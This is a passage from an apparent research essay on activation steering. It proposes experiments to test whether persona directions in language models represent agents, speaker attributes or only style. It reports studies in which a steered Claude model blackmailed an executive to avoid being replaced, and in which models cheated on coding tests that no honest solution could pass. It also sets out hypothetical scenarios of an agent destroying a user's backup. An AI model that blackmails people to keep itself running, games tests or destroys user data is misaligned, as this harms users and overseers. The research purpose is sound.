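Researchers can exclude tone by restricting the steered model's answers to a letter or a tool call, which is an instruction to a program such as a search engine. A direction that controls only wording should not affect which letter the model picks. A direction for malice should make harmful options more likely whether it represents a character, a speaker attribute, or a general tendency to do harm that is not tied to anyone. The test can therefore provide evidence against the style view, but it can't distinguish between the others.

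Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) came close to this design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. They also gave the model pairs of activities labelled A and B, recorded which letter it gave the higher probability, and used the results to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Helping to defraud elderly people scored 583, and formatting data into tables scored 1374.

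Adding the "blissful" direction to the words describing an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a 212-point rise increases the chance that the model chooses an activity from 50% to about 77%. But because the researchers steered the description, as Gilg and colleagues did with their preference vector, they may have changed what the activity seemed to involve rather than what the Assistant wanted.

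A model's tool calls can show effects of steering that don't appear in its text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered OLMo-2-32B in a negative or positive direction and gave it a tool that removed the steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random directions. In one of these turns, it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences and couldn't say how things were going.

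Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar gap in coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as they moved from steering against desperation to steering towards it. In an example with less calm, the model cheated and wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In an example with more desperation, it cheated without any visible emotion in its writing, so a direction can evidently change what a model does without changing its tone.

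Even so, the behavior that changes may not match the direction's label. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built directions for five traits of an agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The autonomy direction raised code execution from none of the agent's tool calls to 48%, and 88% of calls were web searches under the tool-use direction. But all five directions mainly made the agent act more independently and defer less to the user. The autonomy direction affected measured tool use slightly more than measured autonomy.

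Steering can also move a model's words and choices in opposite directions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B while it played economic games. Steering toward altruism raised its average gift out of $100 from $15 to as much as $55. When they steered toward forgiveness, a judge model rated the answers as more forgiving, but in several games the choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal, the model talked about rebuilding trust but sent only about $30. The model was allowed to explain its decisions, so tone could still show in the explanations, but the results illustrate why a test should score the decisions separately.

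The choices also need consequences for someone other than the model. Personality questionnaires measure self-description, by having the model rate the accuracy of statements such as "I don't talk a lot." *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* used steering to move such answers from one extreme to the other. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less well when describing what they would do in particular situations. Kocielnik and colleagues had already found that steering could change questionnaire answers without changing play in gambling games.

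The main confound is the wording of the options. A direction that makes cruel vocabulary more probable could favour an option containing cruel words, even if the model answers only "B". Researchers should describe the harmful option pleasantly and the harmless one harshly in half the trials, and swap which letter labels each option. Gilg and colleagues also found that their preference vector could override refusals, so a rise in harmful choices might only show that the model had become less likely to refuse. To test for this, researchers should include harmful options that the model would not normally refuse.

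### Two speakers in one scene

In a dialogue between a cruel character and a kind one, a speaker attribute such as malice should apply to only one of them. Suppose a cruel countess and her kind gardener both know that the nephew's wine is poisoned. Researchers could measure activation along the malice direction at each speaker's name, before the line begins. They could then test whether steering changes one character but not the other.

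Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar measurement for emotions. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly perpendicular set for the emotion of the other speaker. The directions were much the same whether the speakers were a user and an Assistant or two people with generic names. So the model distinguishes speakers by their place in the conversation and has no separate set of directions for the Assistant. The coordinate view predicts this reuse.

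Sun and Zhang found a related distinction between the model's own conduct and its expectations of others. When the model predicted how much another player would give, a direction built from expectations of others had a larger and more consistent effect than the ordinary altruism direction.

Measurements alone can mislead, because a model may not use the information that researchers find in its activations. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." From the activations at Bob's words, they could read both Bob's trait and Alice's, along nearly perpendicular directions. They then copied in activations from a list where Alice and a third character had swapped traits, and asked for the name of the tall one. The answer changed when they copied the activations at those two characters' own words, but not when they copied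 the activations at the words of the characters who followed them, which also contained the swapped traits.

Researchers should subtract the malice direction while the model reads lines already in the scene, then stop steering and ask what each character does next. For each character, the model answers with a letter to choose between warning the nephew and letting him drink. Steering while the model writes the countess's lines wouldn't separate the views, because on any view only her lines would change, since even a tone control acts only where someone adjusts it.

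The following numbers are invented. They give the probability that each character lets the nephew drink:

| Lines on which researchers subtract the malice direction | Countess | Gardener |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% |
| The countess's earlier lines | 50% | 18% |
| The gardener's earlier lines | 86% | 10% |

Steering the countess's lines lowers her figure by 40 points, while steering the gardener's lines lowers it by 4. The 36-point difference measures how specific the effect is to her. The gardener's difference is 10 − 2 = 8 points, which is smaller partly because he was already unlikely to let the nephew drink. If the direction set a general level of harmfulness for the whole scene, steering either character's lines might lower the countess's figure to 70%, and the difference would be zero. A style control should leave the decisions almost unchanged, because the earlier lines keep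 their wording and the answer is a letter.

A difference of 36 points would favour a speaker attribute, but it would not show that the model represents the countess as an agent. To test that, the researchers could add a version in which she doesn't know about the poison. She would then let her nephew drink whether or not she was malicious, so the rate at which she does so might be 98% without steering and 97% with it. Removing her malice would then have an effect of 40 points when she knows and 1 point when she doesn't. If the model's output depended only on her malice, the effect would be about the same in both versions.

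Speaking order is the main confound in this test. A model may give more weight to the most recent line, so each character should speak last in half the scenes. Subtracting a random direction of the same size on the same lines would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the activations.

### A blocked route to the same end

Someone with an aim looks for another way to achieve it when the first one fails. Suppose a steered model is managing a user's files and tends to delete the only backup. Researchers remove its permission to delete, but leave it two other harmful actions that are equally easy, overwriting the backup with a blank file and sending the user's private photos to a colleague.

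If the model represents an agent who wants to destroy the data, it should choose to overwrite the backup. If it represents only that the speaker is malicious, it should do more harm but have no particular preference for harm that destroys the data. On the view that no character is needed, the model might try to delete the file again or choose whichever harmful action most resembles its training data. If the persona vector controls only style, the model should write ruder messages and leave the backup intact.

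Overwriting a file is similar to deleting one, so a model might choose it by association. Researchers could control for this by adding an action that sounds like deletion but leaves the data safe, such as deleting a spare copy. A model with the goal of destroying the data would have no reason to choose that action.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they did not block any route. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that another AI system was about to replace, and it discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of trials without steering, 72% when steered towards desperation, and none when steered towards calm. Under strong steering towards anger, it sometimes told the whole company about the affair instead.

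The model changed its action but did not keep the same aim, because telling everyone gives up the leverage that might have saved the assistant's job. An enraged person might do the same, so the result fits a character whose aim has changed from survival to revenge. It also fits a direction that only makes aggressive actions more likely. Only a test that fixes the aim in advance could distinguish these explanations.

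Models can sometimes achieve the same goal in different ways. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write multi-step programs and found 122 attention heads that carried information about the next step. They recorded the output of these heads while the model wrote Python, then inserted it while the model was partway through a C++ program. The model then carried out the same step in C++, with different code, up to 96% of the time.

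The model was much worse at getting around obstacles. The researchers started a line of code for it and checked whether it could still complete the intended step. It succeeded about 97% of the time with a helpful start, 63% with a start it could easily ignore or adapt to, and 15% with one that led in the wrong direction. In one task, the model had to count words beginning with a vowel, and the line began "0 +". It added a complex number and labelled it a placeholder, although its activations still indicated that it should be looking for vowels.

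The model had to continue the line without reasoning first, so the low figure may understate what it can do. These goals also came from a user's list, whereas a steered model isn't told what it is supposed to want. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. It combined tests of behaviour with measurements of activations while a model navigated a grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with a rough internal map. A test of the steered model should likewise check whether its activations contain the supposed aim before the model tries the second route.

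### What lasts after steering stops

A character should still have the same aims a few sentences later. Researchers can test this by steering a model for a few tokens, stopping, and checking whether its later behaviour still differs. But the steered tokens remain in the text. If the model has written "Sorry", it will probably continue with a refusal even if nothing else inside it has changed.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering one to five tokens often had much of the effect of steering the whole response. They tested four models on tasks that included refusing harmful requests and being polite. In another task, brief steering at the start affected how the model formatted its final answer after long mathematical reasoning, which the first word alone doesn't easily explain. Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell from their experiments whether the effect travels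 through a lasting internal state or through the text already written.

Replacing that text with neutral text is difficult. If researchers replaced the words and recalculated the activations, no trace of the steering could remain, whichever view is correct. If they kept the old activations, part of the steering would remain, because the model would still use them when processing later tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this effect to steer a model by editing its stored activations once, after it has read the prompt.

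In a better design, researchers would steer the model while it reads a fixed remark about the weather, then stop steering and ask it to make an unrelated decision, again by letter. Because the remark is neutral, this would measure the effect of steering carried by the stored activations. For comparison, a second copy would read a response written under steering, with its activations calculated normally, to measure the effect carried by the words.

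If the stored activations represent a character, they should affect decisions on new subjects. A style control might affect the tone of the next few sentences but not the decisions. On the coordinate view, the change could last until a new message moved the model to a different position. That might happen quickly, because the latest message predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis well. On the view that no character is needed, there is little reason to expect decisions to stay changed after the steering stops.

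*Where is the Mind?* reports the experiment that comes closest to this design. Editing Qwen's stored activations changed how it described itself, even though the text stayed the same. But a self-description is weaker evidence than a decision, and the edit covered the assistant's earlier words throughout the conversation, not just a few tokens.

Other studies suggest that steering does not quickly create a self-sustaining state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases the researchers followed up, subtracting the vector removed the effect unless it was done late in the network. The experiments used word tasks and traced the effect through the layers for a single answer, so they don't show what happens over a conversation.

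Models can even recover while the steering continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards irrelevant subjects, it interrupted itself in 3.8% of cases with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. The relevant text it had just written explained only part of this recovery. Some other process in the model also counteracted the steering, and in a persistence test it could erase a change that would otherwise have lasted.

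Sofroniew and colleagues looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their feelings or talked about something unrelated. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers did not accept the classifier as evidence of a lasting state. They suggest that the model may instead retrieve a character's emotion from stored activations when needed.

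An agent may not need a lasting state. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave their model a list of programming tasks and the code for the first two, then replaced its activations for the list with those from a different list. The model carried out the other list's next task 89% of the time, compared with 6% when they instead replaced its activations for the code written so far. The model seemed to keep to its goal by repeatedly going back to the instructions. A model could likewise work out the countess's plan by going back to the beginning of the scene before each line. Failing the persistence test would therefore not rule out a represented agent.

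### Writing a villain without acting like one

A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without wanting to poison anyone. A model that represents the Assistant and the countess as different characters should be able to do the same, but Nadaf's restriction on weight changes damaged the writing of villains far more than it reduced misbehaviour.

A new test should compare two ways of removing the disposition. Researchers could retrain a misaligned model on a small number of good examples, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or project the malice direction out of its weights. Both the character view and the coordinate view predict that the retrained model will still write good villains, because retraining changes the Assistant but leaves malice available for other speakers. They also predict that projecting the direction out will make the villain writing worse as well as reduce the misbehaviour.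 If misbehaviour and villain writing share weights but involve no speakers, both should tend to decline together after either treatment. On the style view, removing the direction would make a villainous countess sound less sinister, but her plan to poison her nephew would be as good as before.

Safety training complicates the comparison. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that this training makes models worse at portraying villains, so a poor portrayal may reflect a general reluctance to write harmful text. Quality also varies widely between similar characters. Kate from *East of Eden* received an average penalty of 3.70 and Lilith from *City of Glass* received 1.89, although they shared four of their five listed traits, including cruelty and selfishness. A fair test would compare the same model's scores on many villains before and after the treatment.

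The judges should also assess the plot separately from the dialogue, because a cartoonish villain might otherwise score higher than a quiet one with a workable plan. They could read a plain summary of what the countess does and decide whether her plan makes sense given what she knows.

### Combining the tests

The table gives the result that each view most naturally predicts. Supporters of a view could often adjust it to fit a different result, so researchers should record their predictions before running the tests.

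| Test | Represented agent | Style control | Coordinate for the speaker | No character needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices without tone | Choices change to suit the character's aims | No change | Choices change to suit the trait | Harmful choices increase |
| Two speakers | One speaker changes, depending on what that speaker knows | Decisions stay the same | One speaker changes | Both speakers change |
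| Blocked route | Another route to the same end | No harmful action | Other harm, with no fixed end | The same action again, or a familiar kind of harm |
| Persistence | Decisions stay changed, unless the model recalculates the character from the text | Only tone may last | The change lasts until new text moves the speaker | Little lasts |
| Writing villains after retraining | Villains remain convincing | Plots stay the same, but dialogue may become flatter | Villains remain convincing | Villains get worse as misbehaviour falls |

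A general tendency to do harm is enough to change a model's choices. A speaker attribute is enough to change one speaker without changing another. A model could get around an obstacle because it is good at solving problems, regardless of which character it is playing. Stored activations could preserve a tone of voice, and a model could stop portraying villains because it had learned to refuse.

The strongest case for a represented agent would combine the first three tests in the same model, using the same direction. Steering would have to change decisions when tone can't show, change one speaker's decisions but not the other's, and make that speaker take a new route when the usual one is blocked. Most importantly, the effect would have to depend on what the speaker knows, because a malicious speaker attribute could explain much of the rest.

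Researchers would also need to change the speaker's knowledge inside the model without changing the text. If they removed the countess's knowledge of the poison from the activations, she should stop avoiding the wine and stop urging her nephew to drink it so that she can get his money. Finding that knowledge with a probe would not be enough, since truth probes can track a character's beliefs by reading activations that don't affect the character's answers. If changing one belief coherently changed several of her actions, it would be reasonable to say that the model represents her as an agent.
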